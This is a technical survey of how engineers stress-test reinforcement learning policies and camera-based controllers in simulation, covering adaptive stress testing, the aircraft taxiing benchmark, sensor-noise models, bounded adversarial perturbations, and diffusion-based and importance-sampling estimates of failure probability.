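# Stress testing neural-network policies and image-based controllers

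## Learned controllers in a feedback loop and how they are stress tested

Stress testing means pushing a system beyond its normal conditions to find out where it breaks. For controllers trained by machine learning, engineers do most stress testing in simulation. Mature controllers fail rarely, so thousands of ordinary trials may never produce a failure. Engineers therefore use a search program that disturbs the simulated world a little at each time step, for example by adding noise to a sensor, altering pixels in a camera image or making a pedestrian cross at a bad moment. The program looks for a sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure, such as a car hitting something or an aircraft leaving the runway. Researchers have used this method on aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars and ships.

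A reinforcement learning policy is one kind of learned controller. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation of the state to an action and is trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the textbook example of a pole balanced on a cart. The policy receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and outputs a horizontal force. A run repeats this cycle of observation and action until the policy completes the task, fails or reaches a time limit (*DreamTest*, 2026).

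The other kind of learned controller maps camera images to actions. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) covers both designs in use, a single network that maps pixels to actions and a chain of modules. In the usual chain, a perception network estimates the state from the image and a control law turns the estimate into an action. The two kinds of controller can also be combined, as in one emergency braking system where a perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle from an image and a reinforcement learning policy then picks the braking force.

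Both kinds run in a closed loop. At time t the world is in state sₜ, a sensor h produces an observation, the controller π picks a control action, and the dynamics f carry the world to its next state:

oₜ = h(sₜ, ξₜ),  uₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The extra input ξ represents anything that changes the observation while the state stays fixed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses this form to distinguish state-based systems from vision-based ones. In a state-based system, the sensor returns the state itself and ξ has no effect. In a vision-based system, the sensor is a camera, the observation has far more dimensions than the state, and ξ includes factors such as lighting and weather.

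### The taxiing task

Much of the work on camera controllers uses one example. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with photorealistic graphics. A camera on the right wing supplies the images. Two numbers make up the state: the crosstrack position p, which is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write the motion over a time step Δt as

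p ← p + v Δt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the taxi speed, L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The perception network outputs estimates p̂ and θ̂, and a proportional law sets φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂. These gains make sense only with angles in degrees. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead then gets 3.7° of steering; in radians the same law would ask for more than half a turn of the wheel. A run fails when |p| exceeds 10 m, the edge of the runway.

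*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses one image per second and a slightly different control law for the task, with a rudder command of 0.015p̂ + 0.008θ̂. In Akinwande and colleagues' version, the aircraft moves in steps of 0.05 s, the steering angle changes once a second, and a run lasts 16 s.

Two different perception networks have similar names. One is TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, report that Boeing required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, which is much stricter than staying on the runway. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe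 what is very probably the same network, though they credit it only to "industrial collaborators". The network they describe takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

Julian and colleagues designed the small taxiing network, TinyTaxiNet, so that a proof tool could handle it quickly. They crop the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each image, convert it to grey, and divide it into 128 boxes. Each box becomes one pixel, the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which keeps the painted lines visible. They then shift the mean brightness to 0.5 to make the network less sensitive to changes in light. The network takes the resulting 8-by-16-pixel image as input and has three hidden layers with 32 ReLUs (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero). In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft was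 never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

### Robustness around one image

A network verifier is a program that proves a property of a neural network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. The user supplies a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier either proves that no input in X leads to an output in Y (UNSAT) or returns an input that does (SAT). The labels refer to whether a violation is satisfiable, so SAT means that the network violates the property.

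With images, the usual property is local robustness. Take one image x and let every pixel change by at most δ. The network is robust around x if its output f then moves by less than ε:

‖x̃‖∞ < δ  ⟹  |f(x + x̃) − f(x)| < ε

This is a statement about one picture and one output, but whether the aircraft stays on the runway depends on a sequence of pictures, each of which depends on how the controller responded to the earlier ones.

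A small calculation with the taxiing equations, in one-second steps, shows the gap. Suppose, generously, that a verifier has established robustness for every image along the runway, so the estimated heading is never off by more than 1°. Suppose also that the estimate is 1° too high in every image and that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

A simplified controller might steer on heading alone, with φ = −0.44θ̂. The aircraft turns until its estimated heading is zero, when its true heading is −1°. It then drifts sideways at 5 × sin 1° = 0.087 m/s. This drift is small relative to the 20 m wide runway, and no single image looks alarming, but nothing in the loop corrects it, so the aircraft crosses the runway edge after about 117 seconds.

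Under the full law, φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, with the same heading error, the aircraft drifts to the negative side until the position term cancels the heading term. This happens when 0.74p = −0.44, or p = −0.59 m, with the aircraft again parallel to the runway. It is 0.50 m off the centreline after ten seconds and then settles at 0.59 m. If the error affects only a single image, the aircraft strays about 7 cm and returns to the centreline.

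The two cases have the same perception network, robustness proof and error, but only one aircraft leaves the runway. The difference comes from the control law and the dynamics, which a proof about the network's outputs does not cover. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) models errors in the taxiing task the same way, as bounded additions to the estimated position and heading. The danger of an error also depends on the system's state. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that the same prediction error is far more dangerous for a fast drone beside a wall than in an empty hallway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds that a system using TaxiNet can reach an error state even when the network's outputs stay within their safe range.

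A constant error of 1° is also an optimistic assumption, because real perception errors depend on the view, and the view depends on where earlier errors have taken the vehicle. Research on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has studied this problem as compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small mistake moves the robot into a situation that the expert's demonstrations hardly cover, where the policy does worse and makes a larger mistake. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that are stable when the expert is in control. A test therefore has to run the controller in the feedback loop. It is also possible to prove properties of the whole loop by computing every state it can enter.

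### From any failure to the most likely one

In stress testing, a disturbance is the change that the test introduces at a time step. It can be noise on an observation, a gust of wind, another driver's manoeuvre or a change to the pixels. Its symbol in the literature is a, for "action", because choosing a disturbance is the searcher's action (u above is the controller's output). A failure is a run of the loop that breaks the safety requirement, here by reaching |p| > 10 m. A disturbance model is a probability distribution p(a) over disturbances, which engineers fit to data or write down from expert knowledge.

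*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals a search can have. Falsification looks for any run that violates a formal requirement, however unlikely the run is. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violating run with the highest probability under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation approximates how often violations happen overall.

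The argument for bringing in probability is practical. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that in many domains a search can almost always reach some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. A list of such cases does not help the people who have to fix the controller. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely disturbance sequence that ends in failure. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the step probabilities. The logarithm is an increasing function, so maximising the product is the same as maximising a sum:

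maximise log p(a₀) + log p(a₁) + … + log p(a_T₋₁), subject to s_T being a failure

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so AST turns this constrained problem into a reward function. In the form that Julian and colleagues use, it has three cases:

- 0, if the current state is a failure;
- log p(a), on an ordinary step, when the run has not ended;
- −α − β × Dist(s), if the run ends without a failure.

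Dist(s) measures how far the final state was from a failure, for instance the remaining distance to the runway edge. The constants α and β are very large, so any failure, however improbable, ranks above any safe run. Among safe runs, the distance term favours near misses, which guides the search until it finds its first failure. After that, the search can improve on the failure only through the log p terms.

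A made-up example shows how the scores rank runs. Each step has no disturbance with probability 0.9, a small one with probability 0.09, or a large one with probability 0.01, with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000 per metre. A run that fails after three large disturbances scores 3 × log 0.01 = −13.8. One that fails after eight small disturbances scores 8 × log 0.09 = −19.3, so the run with large disturbances scores higher because it is about 230 times more likely. A run of twenty undisturbed steps that ends safely, 4 m short of the edge, scores −14,002.

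Lee and colleagues' version gives every failure the same positive reward, however severe, and penalizes a safe run by its miss distance. When disturbances are continuous, p(a) is a probability density, so its logarithm depends on the unit of measurement. Changing the unit adds the same constant to log p(a) at every step. Because runs take different numbers of steps to fail, this can reverse the ranking of a short, violent run and a long, gentle one.

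Koren and colleagues note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failing run individually, so many unlikely runs can still add up to a substantial risk. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failing run. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

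### Tree search and Q-learning as searchers

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose root is the starting state and whose branches are disturbances. Each iteration walks down from the root. At a state s it picks the disturbance a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, a)), where Q is the average total reward that has followed this choice so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried that disturbance there. The square-root term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The search adds a new disturbance at s when the number already tried there is below kN(s)^α (this α is a tuning constant, unrelated to the penalty), so the tree widens slowly even when the options are endless. When the search reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state, plays the rest of the run with random disturbances,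 and uses the total reward to update Q at every state on the way back to the root. Lee and colleagues also record the best run separately, since it may well have occurred in the random part, which the tree does not store.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of averages with a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) for any state. After each simulated step, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to shrink the difference. An update for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, whereas tree search learns about each state separately. The resulting disturbance policy can choose how to alter the image from any starting position on the runway, while a tree applies only to the starting state at its root. Training the network takes more simulation than growing a tree.

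### What the simulator has to provide

Both algorithms need only black-box access to the simulator, meaning they can run it without knowing its equations. Julian and colleagues list four functions that suffice: Initialize loads a state, Step advances the simulation by one time step under a given disturbance, IsTerminal checks whether the run has ended, and IsFailure checks whether it has failed. According to Sitorus and colleagues, testers usually work this way because the inner model is unknown, too complex to reason about, or deliberately hidden to protect a supplier's intellectual property.

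Sometimes the search cannot even access the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues tested an aircraft collision-avoidance program that came as a compiled file and kept hidden memory between calls. They had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator generated the disturbances from those seeds. If all randomness in the simulator comes from that generator, the same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier state by replaying its seeds from the start. Step then has to report only the probability of what just happened, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a promising disturbance by changing its seed slightly.

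Sitorus and colleagues use a different method for ships, where the simulator combines compiled models from several suppliers and exposes only part of the state. They search with a recurrent version of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its network carries information forward from earlier observations to make up for what the current one lacks.

A stress test can treat the simulator as a black box and still need access to the controller's internals. In the taxiing test by Julian and colleagues, X-Plane is a black box, but the network verifier that computes each pixel disturbance needs the perception network's weights.

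## Adding noise to what a reinforcement learning policy observes

Some policies receive the state as a short list of numbers, and the simplest way to disturb them is to make those numbers slightly wrong. The searcher leaves the rest of the loop alone and adds a disturbance aₜ to the observation:

oₜ = sₜ + aₜ

Suppose a simulated pole on a cart leans 2° to the right. The searcher picks an error of −1.5°, so the policy receives 0.5° and pushes the cart too gently. The simulator applies this weak push to the pole at its true angle of 2°, and the pole leans further. At the next step, the searcher adds a new error to the new true angle. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) stresses that the perturbation changes only what the policy observes, while the physics continues from the true state. An error can therefore do harm only by changing the policy's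 action.

The searcher controls the noise and every other source of randomness in the simulator, such as a pedestrian's movements, but not the policy's actions or the equations of motion. Designs differ in how much information about the current state the searcher receives. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced a neural network as the searcher and reported that it found failures that were more likely than those found by tree search, but the network needed the simulator's internal state as input. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced it with a recurrent network that receives only the starting state and its own previous disturbance, which is enough because nothing else in the simulation is random.

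The test case is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The searcher sets six numbers per step for the sensor noise and the pedestrian's acceleration, for up to 50 steps, so a single run can involve 300 choices. Each training run starts from a random situation, with the car between 26 and 44 m from the crosswalk, so one trained searcher covers the whole range.

The searcher chooses its errors using information that a noisy sensor lacks. The likelihood term in the AST reward measures how probable those errors would be if they occurred by chance.

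### A spike against a drift

Suppose that the errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The log-density of one error is

log p(a) = −a²/(2σ²) − log(σ√(2π))

The last term is the same at every step, so it cancels when two runs have the same length. Noise then lowers the log-likelihood of each step by a²/(2σ²) compared with a step without noise.

Suppose a nine-step run fails if its errors add up to 6σ. A single error of 6σ lowers the log-likelihood by 36/2 = 18, relative to a run with no error. Nine equal errors of 2σ/3 lower it by 2/9 each, or 2 in total. The difference of 16 makes the nine small errors about nine million times as likely as the single large one.

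The gap arises because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Halving an error quarters its penalty, so two half-size errors together have half the penalty of the original. Splitting the 6σ evenly over n steps gives a total penalty of 18/n, the lowest possible for any split over those steps. The most likely failure over a fixed horizon is therefore often a run of small errors in one direction, none of which would look suspicious in a sensor log. The sum of nine independent errors has a standard deviation of 3σ, so it exceeds 6σ by chance in about 2.3% of runs, while a single error exceeds 6σ about once in a billion draws.

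The most likely failing run is a smooth drift, but it is not typical, because real failures would scatter around it. Among runs whose errors sum to exactly 6σ, about a quarter of the individual errors have the opposite sign to the sum.

The example also assumes that every error counts equally, as if the loop never corrected anything. In the taxiing example, however, the aircraft returned to the centreline after a single bad image. If the error aₜ at each step has a weight wₜ, the failure with the lowest total penalty makes aₜ proportional to wₜ, and that penalty is 18/Σwₜ². If the loop corrects half of the remaining effect at every step, this failure has an error of 4.5σ at the last step, 2.25σ at the step before and so on backwards, for a total penalty of 13.5. The errors are concentrated in the last few steps, which makes this failure much closer to the spike than to the drift.

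### Noise that persists

Lee and colleagues state that these sums assume the disturbances are independent across time. Real sensor faults often violate this assumption. For example, a miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction all day.

Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the standard deviation is still σ. Leaving out the normalizing constant, the negative log-likelihood of the nine equal errors falls from 2 to 0.32. For a spike in the middle of the run, it rises from 18 to 171, because both the sudden jump and the sudden return to zero are improbable under this noise model. The drift, with its nine equal errors, was already the most likely failure, but a tester who assumes independence would badly underestimate how likely it is.

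Other faults can change which failure ranks as most likely. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) tests trained policies with sensors that get stuck at an old value or drop to zero. Each fault takes effect with probability 0.05 and lasts five steps. If the true reading stays at 3σ while the sensor reads zero, the policy receives five readings that are each wrong by 3σ, a summed error of 15σ. Leaving out normalizing constants, the independent Gaussian model gives these five errors a negative log-likelihood of 22.5. The fault model treats them as the result of one event, with a negative log-likelihood of −log 0.05 = 3.0. If failure needs a summed error of 12σ, the value for nine equal Gaussian errors is 8, so a sensor dropping to zero becomes the most likely cause of failure.

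*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to policies, includes a fault that shuffles the values of some state variables across time, as a software defect might if it assigned readings to the wrong signals. This fault is harder to score because the sensor really does produce each value, but the sequence no longer matches any possible motion. A disturbance model that scores each reading separately would rate such a run as ordinary.

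### The scale of the noise and the form of the penalty

If the searcher disturbs only one sensor and all runs have the same length, the choice of σ does not affect the ranking, because halving σ multiplies every penalty by four. The choice matters once the searcher can also disturb something else. Suppose a collision requires either a total sensor error of 6 m over nine steps or an unusual pedestrian movement with a penalty of 4. With σ = 1 m, the sensor drift has a penalty of 2 and is the most likely failure. With σ = 0.5 m, its penalty is 8, and the search would report the pedestrian's movement instead.

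In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) ran such a mixed test on the crosswalk scenario. They gave the position and velocity noise a variance of 0.1 and the pedestrian's sideways acceleration a variance of 0.01. In the more likely collisions, the pedestrian walked almost normally and sensor noise gave the car the wrong distance or speed. That finding depends on the chosen variances as well as on the car.

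*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its noise model from a sensor requirement instead of measuring a real sensor. Its argument is that a sensor that meets the requirement should have errors no larger than the model's, so the car should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This is a sensible way to set σ, but the requirement would also have to limit how long errors persist, since a sensor with small errors in the same direction can be worse than one with larger independent errors.

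Some AST rewards use a substitute for the log-likelihood. Koren and Kochenderfer, for example, penalize each step by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean in units of standard deviation. For a single sensor this is |a|/σ, without the square. The spike then has a penalty of 6, and the nine equal errors have a total penalty of 9 × 2/3 = 6, so the drift no longer scores better than the spike. If one step matters even slightly more than the others, putting the whole error there gives the highest reward.

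The penalty for runs without failure can also change what the search finds. If the penalty is 10 and the most likely failure reduces the reward by 18, a safe run with little disturbance scores better than any failure, and the best strategy is to find nothing. Koren and Kochenderfer prevent this with a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 per metre of remaining distance. But a searcher that learns by trial and error picks its disturbances partly at random and learns from the average reward. Suppose its drift reduces the reward by 2 and causes a failure in 99% of attempts, while its spike reduces the reward by 18 and causes a failure in 99.9%. With a penalty of 100,000, the average rewards are about −1,002 for the drift and −118 for the spike, so the searcher learns the spike. With a penalty of 1,000, they are about −12 and −19, so it learns the drift. The tester can correct for this afterwards by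 ranking the recorded failures by likelihood alone, but only among those the search happened to find.

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes a softer objective, c(X) − λp(X), which the search minimises. The term c falls as the run X gets closer to breaking the requirement, p is the probability of the run, and λ sets how much that probability counts. This single formula can be easier to optimise than one with separate cases for safe and failing runs. However, a large λ can rank a likely near miss above an unlikely failure. If c keeps falling as a violation gets worse, a small λ favours the most severe failure over the most likely one.

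### Experiments on trained policies

Few published experiments combine a search for likely failures, noise on the observations and a trained policy. In the pole-balancing test of Koren and colleagues, the searcher pushes the cart but does not change the observations. The crosswalk studies disturb the sensors, but the car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) stress-tests a driving policy trained by deep Q-learning, but the searcher steers the eight nearest vehicles.

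Recent work on observation noise mostly concerns driving. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applies AST to a commercial driving system, adding noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sensor noise that makes a car crash at an intersection.

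The closest example is a simulated lunar lander that Delecki and colleagues tested. They computed a policy table for a simplified version of the task in which the lander knows its full state, then trained a neural network to copy the table. The lander measures its angular rate, horizontal speed and altitude with independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.02, 0.1 and 1.0, respectively. A Kalman filter estimates the lander's state from these measurements, and the network acts on that estimate. A run fails if the lander touches down faster than 6 m/s.

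The search method is related to adaptive stress testing (AST), but it samples many failing runs in proportion to their probability, while AST looks for the single most likely one. It uses gradients through the whole simulation, so it needs a simulator that can supply them. The search drew 30 chains of 1,000 samples, and a separate optimiser chose each chain's starting point. About 16% of the samples were failures, compared with 0.003% for plain random sampling and 0.024% for particle Gibbs, a sampler that works without gradients.

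These rates overstate the practical gain, because gradients take a long time to compute. The gradient-based search took 375 minutes, and random sampling took 13. The paper reports 0.41 failures per second for the search and 0.17 for random sampling, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It implies about 130 failures in 13 minutes, whereas a failure rate of 0.003% gives about one failure in 30,000 samples. The most likely failure that the search found had 1.8 times the probability density of the most likely one from random sampling. The clearer benefit was variety, since the search covered far more of the space of possible noise sequences.

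In the most likely crash, the altitude error changed direction rather than drifting steadily. The reading was first slightly too low, so the lander behaved as if it were closer to the ground than it was. Then the reading was too high by a larger amount, which kept the lander from increasing thrust at the critical moment. This fits the weighted version of the calculation above, in which errors are largest where they matter most. The Kalman filter also carries early errors forward, so the small errors at the start could contribute to the later one.

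In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used random noise, without any search, to test policies trained by standard reinforcement learning algorithms in the Safety Gymnasium simulator. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting, with one trained policy for each algorithm and task. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or exceeds a safety budget. One policy, trained with proximal policy optimisation, drives a car to a goal. The table shows its results under Gaussian noise on its observations, scaled to the range of each state variable.

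| Noise scale | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.05 | 70.1% | 14.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.10 | 80.7% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

Noise on the policy's actions had little effect by comparison. At a scale of 0.10 and with clean observations, the car failed in 20.4% of episodes. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how failure is defined. Observation noise made this car much less useful, but also made it exceed its safety budget less often. A search that counted only safety violations would target quite different failures from one that counted every unfinished task.

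A sophisticated search for failures is useful when they are rare, as with the lander, which random noise causes to crash in about three of 100,000 runs. A policy that fails in three episodes out of four doesn't need one.

### The worst error inside a fixed bound

Much research on adversarial attacks also disturbs observations, but without modeling how likely each disturbance is. The attacker may choose any observation within a distance ε of the true state, and looks for the choices that reduce the policy's reward the most. The method can be almost identical to AST. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning to observe the state and output an error to add to it.

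Bounded attacks show how badly a policy can do if no error exceeds ε, while AST finds its most likely failure under a given noise model. In the nine-step example, an attacker with ε = σ can reach a total error of 9σ and easily causes a failure. With ε = 0.5σ, the attacker reaches at most 4.5σ, so no attack within that bound can make the policy fail. Gaussian noise would still make the same policy fail in 2.3% of runs, because its errors can exceed 0.5σ.

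Studies usually report the effect of an attack as a drop in reward. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated walking robot's return fell from about 2,000 to 500 once ε reached 1.0, and a running robot's (HalfCheetah) fell from about 2,500 to 1,500 at ε = 2.0. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that a HalfCheetah policy trained on data without attacks did well without noise but much worse under strong attacks. Neither result shows how often a real sensor would produce such errors.

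### A defect or an unavoidable failure

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that overly aggressive attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable. Before engineers try to fix a policy, they need to know whether a better one would have succeeded under the same attack.

Testers can sometimes work out from the physics when a failure becomes unavoidable. Delecki and colleagues also tested a network that balances a pendulum with a motor of at most 2 N·m. Once the pendulum leans more than about 0.5 radians, gravity overpowers the motor and no controller can recover, so the interesting part of a failing run comes before that angle. In a more complicated simulator, the tester can restart from successive states along the failing run and search for any sequence of actions that avoids the failure. The last state with such a sequence is the point of no return.

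The policy's own value estimates are a simpler guide to when its choice of action matters. Du and Driggs-Campbell point out that when a collision is imminent, all actions may have similar estimated values because the choice hardly matters any more. But these estimates come from the policy under test and may be wrong in exactly the situations of interest. When Du and Driggs-Campbell rewarded their search for reaching states where the estimates differed sharply between actions, the failures it found were only slightly more informative than before. A classifier trained on human judgements of danger worked better. In one traffic set-up, it raised the median share of unsafe time steps in the failing runs from 21% to 32%, as measured by a formal set of rules for safe driving.

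A search for actions that would have avoided a failure uses the true state, which the policy never saw, so even if the search succeeds, the sensor may still have caused the failure. A fairer comparison gives another policy the same noisy observations. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the simulator's randomness, so a tester can replay the same case on any policy.

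However, one replay is weak evidence, because another policy might succeed under a particular noise sequence by luck, for instance by ignoring its observations and happening to take the right actions. The tester should therefore compare failure rates over many noise sequences. GS and colleagues tested policies on a task where a simulated robot moves to a goal, with Gaussian noise of scale 0.10 on both observations and actions. One policy failed in 78.7% of episodes and another in 37.9%, so at least half of the first policy's failure rate was avoidable under the same noise. If every available policy fails, the failures may still be avoidable, because a better policy may exist.

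When a task is symmetric, a policy's defects can show up without comparing it to a second policy. Gravity and the motor act on the pendulum equally in both directions, and so did the random torques that Delecki and colleagues applied. Yet failures in which the pendulum fell to the negative side had a mean log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 for the positive side. This difference probably comes from the trained network.

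## Sampling failures and estimating how probable they are

A system can fail in several ways, as the pendulum did when it fell to one side or the other. Each group of similar failing runs is a failure mode. AST searches for the most likely failing run, which may belong to a mode that contributes little to the total probability of failure.

A hypothetical car makes two independent Gaussian errors, measured in standard deviations. It overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead by x₁ and underestimates the closing speed by x₂. If x₁ ≤ −3, the gap looks so short that the car brakes hard unnecessarily and a truck hits it from behind. If x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2, the car brakes too late.

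The most likely case of late braking has both errors equal to 2, for a penalty of 2²/2 + 2²/2 = 4. The most likely case of needless braking has a penalty of 3²/2 = 4.5, so AST would report late braking. But needless braking is more probable overall, at 0.135% compared with 0.052%, because it happens whatever the value of x₂, while late braking requires two unusual errors at once.

The failure distribution describes all failing runs together, each in proportion to its probability:

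p(x | failure) = 1[x fails] p(x) / μ,  μ = ∫ 1[x′ fails] p(x′) dx′

Here x is a whole sequence of disturbances, and 1[x fails] is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one. The constant μ, which makes the distribution integrate to one, is the failure probability. In the example, μ is 0.187%, and needless braking makes up 72% of the failure distribution.

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability μ is plain Monte Carlo, which draws N runs from the disturbance model and takes the fraction that fail. The relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(Nμ), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, regardless of the number of safe runs.

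### Diffusion-based Failure Sampling

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to its training data. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used one to generate sequences of disturbances. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

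1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and record each run's robustness, a measure of how far it stayed from failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for any requested robustness. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the recorded values (the median in most of the tests).
3. Request robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure, generate 10,000 new sequences, and simulate them.
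4. Set a new threshold at the same quantile of the new results. Add the new runs to the collection and retrain on every collected run below the old threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

The requests change how many sequences come from each level of robustness. A perfect diffusion model would still generate the sequences within each level in their true proportions, but a real model has errors and is retrained on its own output. DiFS has no weights to correct for this, so it produces only approximate samples from the failure distribution and no estimate of μ.

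The 2024 tests covered a two-dimensional toy problem, a pendulum, a car at an intersection, a lunar lander and the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. All the controllers were hand-written. Delecki and colleagues collected reference failures by plain Monte Carlo. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting them took two billion runs and 520 days of processor time. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs.

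The table gives results for the two largest problems. Coverage is the share of reference failures that have a generated failure nearby. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to the failure distribution.

| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 noise values) | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
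| | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
| F-16 (1,200 noise values) | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |
| | AST | 41% | 0.002 |

AST's low coverage is expected because it searches for a single failure. The lander's failures formed two modes, each with a roughly constant offset in the observed position and orientation, similar to the drift in the nine-step example.

Reference values also need checking. In the toy problem, a failure requires two standard Gaussian variables to satisfy |x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3. The exact probability of this is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the published Monte Carlo estimate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, probably because of an error in the exponent.

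The 2026 truck study, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied DiFS to a commercial planner in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, AST caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS caused nine in 300. DiFS had only 1,000 training runs here, which may explain why it did much worse than in the earlier tests.

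None of these rates is the truck's failure probability, because AST and DiFS choose disturbances that cause failures. The 2,000 ordinary runs had no failures, so the probability under this noise model is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

The DiFS collisions had an average log-density of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST, so AST had not found the most likely failure. The penalty for safe runs seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers raised it from 1,000 to 10,000 in tuning runs, AST's failure rate rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-density fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The same trade-off appeared in the earlier calculation, where a large penalty led the searcher to choose the spike over the drift.

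The study attributes five of the nine DiFS collisions to the planner, because the truck's brakes were strong enough to prevent them. But the planner received false positions, so a better planner might have crashed too.

### Weighting the failures

Importance sampling estimates μ from runs that fail much more often than normal. It draws them from a proposal distribution q and corrects for the difference with weights:

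μ̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ 1[xᵢ fails],  wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If the proposal distribution makes a run ten times as likely as it is under the original distribution, the run gets a weight of one tenth. The ideal proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly μ, the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to find μ. But computing that weight requires already knowing μ.

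A poor proposal can give an estimate that looks stable but is wrong. In the braking example, suppose a tester centres the proposal on the most likely failure, at x₁ = x₂ = 2, keeps the standard deviations at 1, and draws 10,000 samples. In 99.7% of such experiments, no sample lands in the needless-braking mode, and the estimate is near 0.05% instead of 0.187%. In the rest, usually one sample lands there, with a huge weight. A sample at x₁ = −3.2 and x₂ = 2, for instance, has a weight of about 600 and adds 6 percentage points to the estimate.

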